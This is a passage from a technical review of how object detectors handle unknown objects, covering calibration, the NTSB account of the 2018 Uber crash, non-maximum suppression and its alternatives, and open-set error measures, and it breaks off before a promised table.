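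Recalibration is less reliable on unfamiliar images. In Kuzucu and colleagues' tests, isotonic regression nearly halved Deformable DETR's LaECE₀ on street scenes with added fog, from 18.5 points to 10.0, but slightly raised it on everyday photographs from a different dataset, from 16.4 to 17.2. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports calibration errors of at most 3 points for YOLO detectors in both clear and bad weather, and larger errors for two-stage and transformer detectors outside the conditions they were trained for. These figures are not comparable with LaECE₀, which also measures whether the score reflects how well the box fits.

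None of this work establishes how a detector behaves around unknown classes. A "cow" box on an elephant raises the calibration error only if the test images include elephants. If the detector draws no box on the elephant, the elephant does not enter the calculation. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists ignoring missed objects as a weakness of the localisation-aware measures. Huseljic and colleagues include missed objects in their evaluation, but only annotated ones. If annotators did not mark the elephant, the evaluation counts the detector as correct when it treats the elephant as background.

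### The 2018 Uber crash

Labels matter more when another program acts on them. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the automated driving system had recorded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, supplied the later labels:

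| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
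| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

The system could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. The label determined where the system predicted the object would go. For example, it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. When the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and as a possible obstacle only if the object was directly in the car's path. The woman was walking across the lanes throughout, but each label change discarded the positions that would have shown this.

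The car was about 22 metres away when it predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact. The speeds and braking limits in the report imply that an automatic stop needed roughly 42 metres. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact, when the car was still about 48 metres away, would have left just enough room to stop.

The system's braking rules also contributed to the crash. It was designed to wait one second before braking after it detected an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and not to brake hard if that could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the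 road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

The crash is a poor example of a closed list of labels. "Pedestrian" was a known class, so the woman was not an unknown object in the sense used here. According to the NTSB, the system failed to recognise her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not allow for. The NTSB's timeline gives labels without confidence scores, so it is not evidence of softmax overconfidence either. The system also had a label for unknown objects and used it several times, but this did not make the car more cautious because the path prediction treated unknown objects as stationary.

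Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a newer version and reported that this version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The newer version also contained other changes, so the replay does not show how much keeping the positions helped. In principle, though, keeping them would let the system predict a crossing path even while the label was wrong.

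## How non-maximum suppression and other selection steps use the scores

A detector usually returns several boxes for each object, partly because training treats every region that overlaps an annotated object closely enough as a correct example. Benchmarks count all but one of these boxes as false positives. In *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (Gilg, Teepe and colleagues, 2023), Faster R-CNN's mean average precision on COCO was 13.6% with the duplicates left in and 40.8% with ordinary non-maximum suppression (NMS).

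NMS chooses by score, so the wrong labels on an unknown object can also decide what happens to correct boxes nearby.

### Greedy suppression

Bodla, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Soft-NMS*, trace the general idea back almost 50 years, to programs that detected edges in images. The form that most object detectors use is greedy, meaning that it takes the boxes in order of score and never revises a choice:

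1. Drop every box with a score below a low threshold, such as 0.05.
2. Move the highest-scoring box that is left to the output list.
3. Delete every remaining box whose IoU with that box is at or above a limit, such as 0.5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no boxes are left.

Detectors usually run steps 2 to 4 separately for each class. If a detector instead runs them once for all classes together, it keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the boxes that overlap it, whatever their labels.

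The order of the scores matters because a deleted box cannot delete anything later. Suppose box A overlaps B strongly and B overlaps C strongly, but A and C overlap only a little. If A has the highest score, it deletes B, and C survives. If B has the highest score, it deletes both A and C.

Greedy NMS assumes that scores are comparable between boxes, that a higher score marks a better box, and that strongly overlapping boxes show the same object. These assumptions can fail even for known classes. A class score is a weak indicator of how tightly the box fits, and two horses standing side by side can have strongly overlapping boxes. Changing the overlap limit only trades one kind of error for another because, as Bodla and colleagues explain, a low limit such as 0.3 deletes more correct boxes and a high one such as 0.7 leaves more duplicates.

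### A rider on an unknown animal

In this invented example, a person rides a donkey towards the camera. The detector's classes include cow, horse and person, but not donkey. It returns three boxes:

| Box | Score | IoU with the "cow" box | IoU with the "horse" box |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cow", on the donkey | 0.96 | – | 0.80 |
| "horse", on the donkey | 0.93 | 0.80 | – |
| "person", on the rider | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

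With a limit of 0.5, per-class NMS keeps all three boxes, because no two of them have the same label. The output labels the rider correctly but includes the donkey twice, once as a cow and once as a horse.

NMS across classes starts with the "cow" box. It deletes the "horse" box, which is a duplicate, and then the "person" box, which is the only correct one, because its IoU of 0.55 is above the limit. Only the wrong "cow" box remains.

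If "horse" had scored 0.97 instead of 0.93, the "horse" box would have come first. Non-maximum suppression would then have removed the "cow" box and kept the "person" box, whose IoU with the "horse" box is only 0.45. Whether the output includes the rider therefore depends on which of two wrong labels scores higher. An IoU limit of 0.6 would also have kept the rider here, but it would leave more duplicates in other pictures.

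In every version, the boxes that NMS keeps have their original scores. NMS compares the scores with each other but does not check them against the image. Two different labels with nearly equal scores on one animal might suggest that neither is right, but the "cow" box still has a score of 0.96 after NMS.

### Why the surviving scores tend to be too high

NMS can turn well-calibrated scores into overconfident ones without changing any of them. Suppose nine boxes on a cow and one box on a rock all have a "cow" score of 0.9. If the nine boxes on the cow fit well enough to count as correct, precision is 90%, which matches the confidence. NMS then leaves one box on the cow and one on the rock. Both still score 0.9, but precision is now 50%.

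Choosing the highest score also favours scores that are too high by chance, because class scores vary somewhat from box to box on the same object. Suppose a detector places 20 boxes on an unknown animal, each with a 5% chance of scoring above 0.9 for some known class. If the scores were independent, the chance that at least one exceeded 0.9 would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, and NMS would keep the highest of them. Neighbouring boxes have similar scores, so the real increase is smaller, but a detector still has many more chances to produce a high score on an unknown object than a classifier that scores the picture once.

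Schwaiger, Henne and colleagues (2021), in *From Black-box to White-box*, measured the overall effect of NMS on boxes labelled "person" in COCO images, counting only boxes with a score of at least 0.3. With an IoU limit of 0.5, NMS cut the number of Faster R-CNN's boxes from 37,355 to 4,496. The scores were fairly well calibrated before this step and highly overconfident after it. When a box needed an IoU of at least 0.6 to count as correct, the detection calibration error (D-ECE) rose from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points.

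RetinaNet's scores, by contrast, were too low before NMS, probably because its training loss gives little weight to examples it already classifies well. After NMS, scores below 0.5 were too high and those above 0.5 were still too low. The overall error fell from 23.1 points to 20.9. Selection therefore raises confidence relative to precision, but the final error also depends on the initial scores.

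When Schwaiger and colleagues calibrated the scores before NMS, both detectors were overconfident after it, because NMS changed the precision. A developer should therefore fit the calibration to the detector's final boxes.

### What unknown objects add

Most of these faults also occur when every object belongs to a known class. A pony can get both a "horse" box and a "cow" box, NMS can delete one of two horses that stand close together, and choosing the highest score favours overconfident boxes. But the detector has seen horses in training, so "horse" will usually score highest on the pony, and NMS across classes will then keep the right label. For the donkey, none of the candidate labels is right, and training gives no reason to expect them to score lower than a correct box beside it.

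Unknown objects of different kinds can also receive the same known label. If a donkey stands in front of a camel and the detector labels both "horse", per-class NMS may delete one of the two boxes as a duplicate. Homma, Kikuchi and Ozasa, in *Non-Maximum Suppression for Unknown Class Objects using Image Similarity*, studied this kind of deletion with household objects on a table, from 26 known and 19 unknown classes. Their detector had only one label, "object", so any box could delete any other. In one picture, greedy NMS deleted the box on an unknown object, a tube of toothpaste.

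Homma and colleagues' remedy deletes the lower-scoring of two boxes only if the boxes overlap strongly and their image contents look alike. Comparing the boxes pixel by pixel slightly reduced the share of unknown objects that the detector missed, but comparing their colours increased it. All the miss rates they plotted were between 14.7% and 15.2%. Duplicates also increased more for unknown objects than for known ones. They suggest that the detector placed boxes less accurately on unknown objects, so two boxes on the same object often looked different.

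### Soft-NMS

Bodla and colleagues proposed lowering the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting the boxes. Let $M$ be the highest-scoring box left, and let $b_i$ be another box with score $s_i$. Soft-NMS has a linear and a Gaussian version:

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{IoU}(M, b_i)\bigr) \quad \text{if } \mathrm{IoU}(M, b_i) \ge N_t$$

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i\, e^{-\mathrm{IoU}(M, b_i)^2/\sigma}$$

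The linear version leaves a box's score unchanged when its overlap is below the limit $N_t$, so the score jumps at that limit. The Gaussian version avoids the jump by smoothly lowering the score of every overlapping box, and $\sigma$ sets how strongly. Ordinary NMS is the special case in which the score drops to zero at $N_t$.

Bodla and colleagues illustrate the benefit of Soft-NMS with two overlapping horses that score 0.95 and 0.8. Ordinary NMS deletes the second detection. Soft-NMS might instead lower its score to 0.4 and keep it in the list below more certain detections. On COCO, the Gaussian version of Soft-NMS raised Faster R-CNN's mean average precision from 24.4% to 25.5% and its recall with 100 boxes per image from 37.1% to 45.3%.

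If a program applies soft-NMS to the donkey and rider across classes, the scores become:

| Method | "cow" | "person" | "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy NMS, limit 0.5 | 0.96 | deleted | deleted |
| Linear soft-NMS, limit 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Gaussian soft-NMS, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The rider stays in the list, but a user who looks only at boxes above 0.5 will still see only the incorrect cow detection. If the program applies soft-NMS to each class separately, as Bodla and colleagues did, all three scores stay the same and the donkey again appears twice. Soft-NMS never changes the highest score in each group, so it does not correct a confident wrong label.

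Homma and colleagues add that unknown objects often have low class scores to begin with. If an unknown object starts at 0.3 and has an IoU of 0.6 with a higher-scoring box of the same label, the linear version lowers its score to 0.12, low enough for almost any practical threshold to remove it.

### Calibration that accounts for overlap

Gilg and colleagues replace the fixed rule with one that they fit to data. For each box, they find its largest IoU with any more confident box of the same class. A calibration function $f$ then combines this overlap with the box's score:

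$$\hat s_i = f\Bigl(s_i,\; \max_{k:\, s_k > s_i} \mathrm{IoU}(b_i, b_k)\Bigr)$$

The function $f$ is fitted on labelled images so that the new score $\hat s_i$ estimates the chance that the box is correct. Only the most confident matching box on an object counts as correct, so duplicates count as errors. A box that strongly overlaps a more confident one is probably a duplicate, so it gets a low score. This rescoring deletes no boxes, although the benchmark later evaluates only the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image.

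For Faster R-CNN on COCO, the results were:

| Processing after the network | Mean average precision | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| NMS | 40.8% | 7.82 |
| NMS, then ordinary calibration | 40.8% | 0.22 |
| Soft-NMS, then ordinary calibration | 41.3% | 0.23 |
| Overlap-aware calibration, no NMS | 41.4% | 0.03 |
| Ordinary calibration, no NMS | 13.6% | 0.11 |

The new method matched the best version of soft-NMS, whose settings Gilg and colleagues had tuned on the entire validation set. Across seven detectors, it improved on standard NMS by up to 0.7 points of average precision. The improvement in calibration is harder to judge, because the calibration error is also very low in the last row, where duplicates make the output nearly useless. A list with many duplicates contains many boxes that are almost certainly wrong, and if their scores are near zero, they bring down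 the average error. Most of the improvement in calibration over plain NMS also comes from ordinary calibration, which alone cuts the error from 7.82 points to 0.22.

The method leaves both the "cow" and "horse" boxes on the donkey, because for each box it considers only more confident boxes of the same class. Unknown objects affect the fit only to the extent that they appear in the calibration images, where a "cow" box on a donkey counts as an error. If donkeys are more common where the detector is used than in those images, the new scores will be too high, for the reason given earlier with the formula $s(1-r)$. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can become too high or too low when the data change, and that detection can get worse in scenes much more crowded than the calibration images.

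### Grouping boxes with a graph

The methods above rank boxes by known-class scores, which may be low for an unknown object even when a box fits it perfectly. In *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection*, Liang, Xue and colleagues use a different score and a different way of removing duplicates. Their 2023 detector, UnSniffer, builds on Faster R-CNN.

UnSniffer gives each box a score for how well it encloses an object of any class. Training pushes this score towards 1 for boxes that fit a known object and below 0.5 for boxes that are too large or cover only part of the object. Training excludes boxes that touch no annotated object, since they may contain unknown objects that nobody labelled.

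To remove duplicates, UnSniffer treats the high-scoring boxes as points in a graph and connects each pair with a strength equal to their IoU. It then divides the graph into groups with a method called normalized cut, and keeps the highest-scoring box in each group. The cost of dividing the boxes into sets $A$ and $B$ is

$$\mathrm{Ncut}(A, B) = \frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{assoc}(A)} + \frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{assoc}(B)}$$

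where $\mathrm{cut}(A,B)$ is the total IoU between boxes in $A$ and boxes in $B$. To get $\mathrm{assoc}(A)$, one adds up, for each box in $A$, its IoU with every other box in the graph.

Suppose two elephants have two boxes each. Boxes on the same elephant have an IoU of 0.8, and boxes on different elephants have an IoU of 0.1. Separating the elephants gives a cut of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and an assoc of 2 for each set, so the cost is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Separating a single box from the other three has a cost of 1/1 + 1/3 = 1.33, so the method separates the elephants. Dividing either remaining pair would have a cost of 2, the highest possible, so each pair stays together.

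Greedy NMS would also handle this simple case. The graph is more useful when some boxes cover only part of an object. A box on an elephant's head may overlap the best box too little for NMS to delete it, but it can still be in the same group as the best box because it overlaps other boxes on that elephant.

Liang and colleagues tested this on 504 images that contain only unknown objects, all annotated. With NMS and a fixed number of top-scoring boxes, UnSniffer had a precision of 23% and a recall of 63% on the unknown objects. With the graph, precision rose to 43% and recall fell to 54%. Average precision also fell slightly, from 47.4% to 45.4%, so the graph mainly helps by returning fewer false boxes. On known classes, the complete system had a mean average precision of 46.4%, compared with 48.3% for an ordinary Faster R-CNN.

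UnSniffer uses the graph only for boxes that it may report as unknown. A separate part of the detector produces the known labels. It drops boxes whose energy score suggests an unknown object, then applies ordinary NMS. When UnSniffer combines the known and unknown boxes, it removes an "unknown" box only if its IoU with a known-class box is above 0.98, so it can report the same donkey as both a cow and an unknown object.

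### Detectors without NMS

Some detectors learn to avoid duplicates during training. DETR and its descendants match each annotated object with exactly one prediction and treat every other prediction as "no object", even if its box fits well. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) reports that, as a result, one prediction per object gets a well-calibrated score, while others on the same object keep accurate boxes but get scores close to zero. Adding NMS to such a detector makes little difference. In Gilg and colleagues' tests, it raised DETR's mean average precision from 40.49% to 40.56%.

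The YOLO family has adopted a similar method. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with two output branches that share the rest of the network. During training, one branch may match up to ten predictions with each object, which gives it many correct examples to learn from. The other matches only one, and the trained detector uses this branch by default. Users can switch to the first branch and apply NMS, which typically makes detection slightly more accurate but slower. YOLO models are based on convolutional networks, and Jocher and colleagues note that most such detectors still use NMS.

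These detectors learn to avoid duplicate predictions only for known classes. If donkeys are not a known class, training never includes an example in which one prediction on a donkey is right and the others are wrong, so there is no guarantee that only one will score highly.

Detectors without NMS still have other steps that select boxes by score. YOLO26 considers 8,400 positions in a standard 640-by-640-pixel image, but its default branch returns at most 300 detections. RT-DETR, a fast descendant of DETR, also produces 300 predictions, according to *TrackFlood* (2026). It first uses early estimates of class confidence to choose where those predictions start, as *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers* (2026) explains. An unknown object that resembles no known class may therefore be less likely to get a prediction. Faster R-CNN has a similar early step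 that uses objectness scores to choose which regions reach the classifier.

A limit of 300 boxes rarely matters when the detector only has to find known objects. But if it also outputs boxes labelled "unknown", each patch of grass or wall may get that label, and there can easily be hundreds of such boxes.

### Unknown objects lost in the final selection

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, measured how many unknown objects a detector loses this way. They started from RandBox, an open-world detector that begins with randomly placed boxes and refines them in six stages. They removed its procedure for guessing which unlabelled regions contain unknown objects and added a "not known" output, trained on everything outside the known classes, including plain background.

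The first test had 20 known classes and 15,704 unknown objects. The detector could return 100 boxes per image. Each unknown object had one of five outcomes:

1. No box overlapped the object with an IoU of at least 0.5.
2. Boxes overlapped it, but all of them had known labels.
3. NMS deleted every box on it that had the label "unknown".
4. A box with the label "unknown" survived NMS but was not among the 100 that the detector returned.
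5. The detector returned a box on it with the label "unknown", so it counted as found.

A version with outputs only for the known classes gave a known label to every unknown object its boxes reached, which was 67.3% of all unknown objects. For example, it labelled 66% of the trucks "car". Adding the "not known" output reduced the share given known labels to 0.4%. But the detector still reported only 0.52% of the unknown objects, or about 80 of them. It located and correctly labelled another 61.1%, but dropped them in the final selection.

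The cause was the score used to rank the boxes. Among boxes labelled "unknown", the median "not known" score was 0.84 for background and 0.69 for unknown objects. This makes sense given what the network learned to score, since a zebra looks somewhat like a horse and a patch of grass does not look like any known object. But ranking by this score puts grass ahead of zebras. If an image has 150 background boxes that score about 0.84 and one zebra box that scores 0.69, background boxes fill all 100 places.

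Reversing the ranking of the same boxes, so that those with the lowest "not known" scores came first, raised the share of unknown objects found from 0.52% to 37.6%. This is direct evidence that the selection step, rather than a failure to locate unknown objects, caused most of the losses.

#### Ranking boxes by how well they fit

Zhang and colleagues replaced the class score with a prediction of how well each box fits an object. They call the part of the network that makes this prediction a ranker. For box $i$, the target $\mathrm{IoU}_i$ is the box's highest IoU with any annotated object, and the ranker's score is $s_i$. The training loss is the average error over the set $P$ of boxes with an $\mathrm{IoU}_i$ above 0.3:

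$$L_{\text{rank}} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{i \in P} \lvert s_i - \mathrm{IoU}_i \rvert$$

If two boxes have true IoUs of 0.8 and 0.5 and the ranker predicts 0.7 and 0.6, the loss is 0.1. A perfect box on an unlabelled zebra may have an IoU of zero with every annotated object. Including it in the loss would train the ranker to score it low, so the loss leaves out all boxes with an IoU of 0.3 or less.

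If this cut-off is too low, boxes on unknown objects score barely higher than loose boxes that cover only part of an object, and if it is too high, background boxes score almost as high as boxes on unknown objects. To choose the value without using test data, Zhang and colleagues hid the labels of five of the 20 known classes and treated those objects as unknown. A cut-off of 0.3 gave the best results for both known and unknown objects.

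They also subtracted a constant from the logit for "not known", because between 95% and 99% of the training examples belonged to it, which made that output too high. Without this correction, average precision on the known classes was 7.5 points lower in the same validation test, and the detector found only slightly more unknown objects.

The complete detector, NEST, still labels boxes by their class scores and applies NMS separately to each label, using the class score for known labels and the ranker's score for "unknown". It then returns the 100 boxes with the highest ranker scores, whatever their labels. In the first test, this raised the share of unknown objects found to 43.5% and reduced the share lost in the final selection to 18.7%. Mean average precision on known classes was 62.4%, compared with 63.3% for the version with known-class outputs only.

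#### Results on three benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues used three benchmarks that introduce the 80 COCO classes in four stages. Classes from later stages count as unknown, so the fourth stage has no unknown classes. The table gives unknown recall, the share of unknown objects that the detector finds and labels "unknown". The best result among the earlier detectors in the comparison is in brackets.

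| Benchmark | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-OWODB | 43.5% (24.6%) | 31.0% (26.3%) | 36.4% (29.1%) |
| S-OWODB | 30.8% (24.6%) | 29.8% (28.7%) | 37.3% (31.9%) |
| R-OWODB | 42.5% (14.4%) | 33.1% (13.2%) | 40.9% (22.8%) |

NEST has the highest unknown recall in every case, between 29.8% and 43.5%. On M-OWODB, it also has the best or joint-best average precision on known classes at every stage. On the other two benchmarks, it is best or joint best in three of eight stages and at most 3.3 points behind in the other five. The comparison leaves out two recent detectors that return a varying number of boxes, up to 10,000 per image in the public code of one of them.

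Part of the gain comes from using more of the 100 places for "unknown" boxes. Unknown recall does not count false boxes, so extra guesses cannot lower it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also limited NEST to the number of "unknown" boxes that each of two earlier detectors returned. In the first stage of R-OWODB, OrthogonalDet returned 12.1 per image and found 14.4% of the unknown objects. With the same number, NEST found 20.7%, about half of its unrestricted 42.5%. Across all the stages, NEST found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects as the two detectors when limited to the same number of boxes. The ranker therefore improves unknown recall, but by less than the gain shown in the table.

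NEST can also place an unknown object in a broader group, such as "animal" for a zebra. It represents each group as a region in feature space around the group's known classes, with extra room for classes it has not seen. It learns how much room to leave by hiding known classes during training and learning to place them in the right group. In the third stage of R-OWODB, it chose the right group for 49.5% of the unknown objects it found, and for 26.7% of all unknown objects, including those it missed.

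The ranker does not correct wrong labels. It learns to ignore the class, so it should give a high score to a "car" box that fits a truck well. In the first stage of M-OWODB, Zhang and colleagues counted 4,376 cases in which NEST gave an unknown object a known label. Some of these objects may also count as found, because NMS works separately for each label and can leave both a "car" box and an "unknown" box on the same truck.

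## How open-set errors in detectors are measured

NEST gave unknown objects a known label 4,376 times in a test with 15,704 unknown objects. That number is hard to judge by itself, because some of the labels may have scored 0.9 and others 0.06, and a detector that returned no boxes would have made no such errors. Researchers have proposed several measures of how detectors handle unknown objects, and which detector looks best often depends on the measure.

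### Why average precision hides the problem

Average precision penalises a "cow" box on an elephant as a false detection, but it penalises a "cow" box on a rock in the same way. Dhamija and colleagues point out that the scoring rules of PASCAL VOC and COCO do not separate false detections on unknown objects from those on background texture.

Suppose two detectors each return 80 correct boxes and 20 false ones, in the same order of confidence. The first detector's false boxes are on rocks and shadows, and the second's are on elephants and zebras, which are not among its classes. Their average precision is identical, even though the second detector would make almost no mistakes on a farm where every animal belongs to one of its classes and far more than 20 in a safari park.

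The result therefore depends on what the test images contain. Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024), in *Open-set object detection*, trained seven detectors on the 20 VOC classes and tested them on VOC images, then on a larger set that added COCO images, which contain the same 20 classes and 60 others. Mean average precision on the known classes fell by 17 to 20 points for every detector. Unknown objects probably caused part of this drop. COCO scenes are also more cluttered, which makes the known objects harder to find, and average precision cannot separate the two causes.

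### Absolute open-set error and wilderness impact

The simplest alternative is the absolute open-set error (A-OSE), the number of unknown objects that a detector gives a known label. Miller and colleagues introduced it in their work on robotics. Some papers count boxes instead of objects, so a donkey with both a "cow" box and a "horse" box counts as two errors rather than one.

Dhamija and colleagues proposed wilderness impact (WI), which measures how much unknown objects lower precision. Let $P_K$ be the precision without unknown objects and $P_{K \cup U}$ the precision with them. Then

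$$\text{WI} = \frac{P_K}{P_{K \cup U}} - 1$$

Suppose a detector returns 80 correct boxes and 20 false ones on images without unknown objects, so its precision is 0.80. Adding images with unknown objects produces 15 more false boxes. Precision falls to 80/115, or about 0.696, and the wilderness impact is 0.80/0.696 − 1, or about 0.15.

The same result follows from dividing the 15 new errors by the 100 original boxes. In general, with $TP$ correct and $FP$ false boxes before the unknown objects arrive,

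$$\text{WI} = \frac{TP + FP + \text{A-OSE}}{TP + FP} - 1 = \frac{\text{A-OSE}}{TP + FP}$$

This form shows that a detector can, oddly, lower its wilderness impact by making more ordinary false detections, such as boxes on rocks. If the detector had made 120 of these instead of 20, its wilderness impact would have been 15/200, or 0.075, which is half the original value.

Dhamija and colleagues' protocol trains detectors on the 20 VOC classes and tests them on images that also contain other classes. They found that Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and YOLOv2 respond differently to unknown objects. But detectors of all the current designs often gave unknown objects a known label with high confidence, even though many had been trained with a background class. Dhamija and colleagues concluded that open-set detection was "far from being solved".

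Both measures also grow with the number of unknown objects in the test. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, trained a version of Faster R-CNN on 230 types of traffic sign and tested it with two groups of unknown signs:

| Unknown signs in the test | A-OSE | WI |
|---|---|---|
| First group (55 types) | 964 | 4.7% |
| Second group (115 types) | 1,588 | 7.8% |
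| Both groups | 2,552 | 12.5% |

The last row is the sum of the other two. The figures change between the rows because there are more unknown signs, not because the detector got worse. Neither figure can be compared with results from another test set unless the two sets contain similar numbers of known and unknown objects.

### The choice of threshold

Hosoya and colleagues object mainly that both measures describe a detector at a single operating point. By convention, A-OSE counts every box with confidence of at least 0.05, a value they found in published code because the papers did not state it clearly. For wilderness impact, researchers usually choose the threshold at which the detector finds 80% of the known objects. A user may well want a different threshold.

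Suppose two detectors give four elephants the following scores for their highest known class:

| | Scores | Errors at 0.05 | Errors at 0.50 | Errors at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.96, 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Detector B | 0.75, 0.70, 0.55, 0.02 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

B is better at a threshold of 0.05, worse at 0.50 and better again at 0.80. Hosoya and colleagues plotted A-OSE and wilderness impact for real detectors over the whole range of thresholds, and the ranking also changed with the threshold.

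The effect is large when detectors compute their scores differently. In one test with animals, FCOS, a one-stage detector that uses sigmoids, had an average A-OSE of 39,166, which is 3.5 times Faster R-CNN's 11,252. Its wilderness impact was only 1.2 times as high, at 45.5% against 37.6%. Much of the gap in A-OSE may come from boxes with low scores, which most users would never see.

Both measures also leave out the opposite mistake, labelling a known object "unknown", so a detector can improve its result by calling nearly everything unknown. In the same animal test, Hosoya and colleagues adjusted a setting that makes FCOS use the "unknown" label more readily. At the most extreme value they report, wilderness impact improved from 45.5% to 4.8%, but average precision on known animals fell from 30.2% to 2.3%.

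### A plain baseline against specialised methods

Hosoya and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake over all thresholds by computing average precision separately for known objects and for objects labelled "unknown". This requires a list of the unknown objects that a detector should find, and nobody can write such a list for objects in general. They therefore limited each test to one broad group, such as animals, and split its classes into known and unknown.

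Their baseline adds a rule to an ordinary detector and needs no extra training. For each box, it divides the highest class score by the second highest, and labels the box "unknown" if the ratio is below a limit. For Faster R-CNN on animals, the limit was 15. A box that scores 0.60 for cow and 0.10 for horse has a ratio of 6, so it becomes "unknown". The rule would not have caught the elephant that Faster R-CNN classified as a cow with a confidence of 0.96. Softmax scores sum to 1, so every other class scored at most 0.04 and the ratio was at least 24.

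They compared this baseline with three specialised detectors. ORE is the open-world detector from Joseph and colleagues' 2021 paper. VOS trains with artificial outliers and uses an energy score. OpenDet trains each known class to occupy a compact region of feature space, so that unknown objects are more likely to fall between the regions. The table gives average precision on unknown objects:

| Method | Animals | Vehicles | Birds | Traffic signs |
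|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 15.6% | 0.3% | 19.8% | 0.4% |
| VOS | 6.1% | 6.9% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| OpenDet | 33.0% | 14.4% | 27.0% | 9.9% |
| Baseline with Faster R-CNN | 34.2% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 3.0% |
| Baseline with FCOS | 41.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% | 4.4% |

The baseline beat all three specialised detectors on animals and vehicles. OpenDet was somewhat better than the baseline on birds and clearly better on traffic signs, although its 9.9% on traffic signs is too low for practical use. ORE and VOS did worst in most of the tests, even though both had the advantage of using validation images with examples of unknown classes.

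The comparison favours the baseline slightly more than the table suggests. The FCOS version was weaker on known animals, with 30.3% average precision against 36.8% to 39.4% for the others. The limit on the ratio also varied between datasets, and a developer would have to choose it without seeing the unknown objects. For FCOS on animals, average precision on unknown objects was 41.8% with the limit of 4 that Hosoya and colleagues used and 30.2% with a limit of 1.5, although they report that results are not very sensitive to the limit.

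Their results also show that the older measures can rank the wrong method higher. On birds, VOS made fewer open-set errors than the Faster R-CNN baseline (4,415 against 5,567) and had a slightly lower wilderness impact, while the two were almost equally good on known species. But the baseline's average precision on unknown species was nearly four times as high, so although VOS avoided some wrong labels, it was not good at finding unknown birds.

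### High recall with many false boxes

Unknown recall measures what A-OSE leaves out, but false "unknown" boxes do not lower it.

Ammar and colleagues compared detectors on OpenImagesRoad, a set of road images with 50 known and 113 unknown classes. Like Hosoya and colleagues, they defined in advance which groups of objects count. They also kept every image with an unknown object out of the training set, whereas VOC's training images contain many unlabelled objects from the 60 other COCO classes. One of the detectors was OW-DETR++, their own system, which trains on regions that probably contain unlabelled objects. On test images that contain only unknown objects, the results were:

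| Measure | OpenDet | OW-DETR++ |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown recall | 82.3% | 84.7% |
| Average precision, "unknown" label required | 45.4% | 9.0% |
| Average precision, any label accepted | 32.5% | 56.4% |
| Average precision, "unknown" or a label from the right group accepted | 11.7% | 37.9% |

The two detectors have nearly equal recall. When the "unknown" label is required, OW-DETR++ has a fifth of the other detector's average precision, so it must score many false "unknown" boxes above correct ones. OW-DETR++ is better when labels are ignored. It can place a box on a helicopter but may label it an airplane, which counts as correct in the last row because both are aircraft.

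OpenDet's average precision falls when any label is accepted, even though this rule is more lenient. Ammar and colleagues attribute the drop to OpenDet often returning two boxes for an unknown object, one labelled "unknown" and one with a known label. When labels are ignored, the second box is a duplicate and counts as a false positive. Hosoya and colleagues saw the same double detections in several systems. An object with two such boxes counts as found in unknown recall and as an error in A-OSE, so adding the two figures can count it twice.

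### AUROC counts only the boxes that a detector returns

A separate line of research keeps an ordinary detector and adds a score, such as energy, that decides whether each of its boxes belongs to a known class. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, examined the usual test for these systems, which dates from the 2022 paper on VOS. It has three steps:

1. Train a detector on VOC or on BDD100K, a set of driving scenes.
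2. Run it on its ordinary test images and treat every box as known. Then run it on images from COCO and OpenImages that supposedly contain no known classes, and treat every box as unknown.
3. Compute how well the added score separates the two groups of boxes, usually as AUROC.

This procedure doesn't check where the boxes are. Suppose a detector trained on street scenes is given a picture of camels and puts its only box, labelled "car", on a rock. If the added score rejects that box, AUROC improves even though the detector missed the camels. If the detector returns no boxes, the picture doesn't affect AUROC.

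Such pictures were common. The table gives the share of "unknown" test images in which Faster R-CNN returned no box above its confidence threshold:

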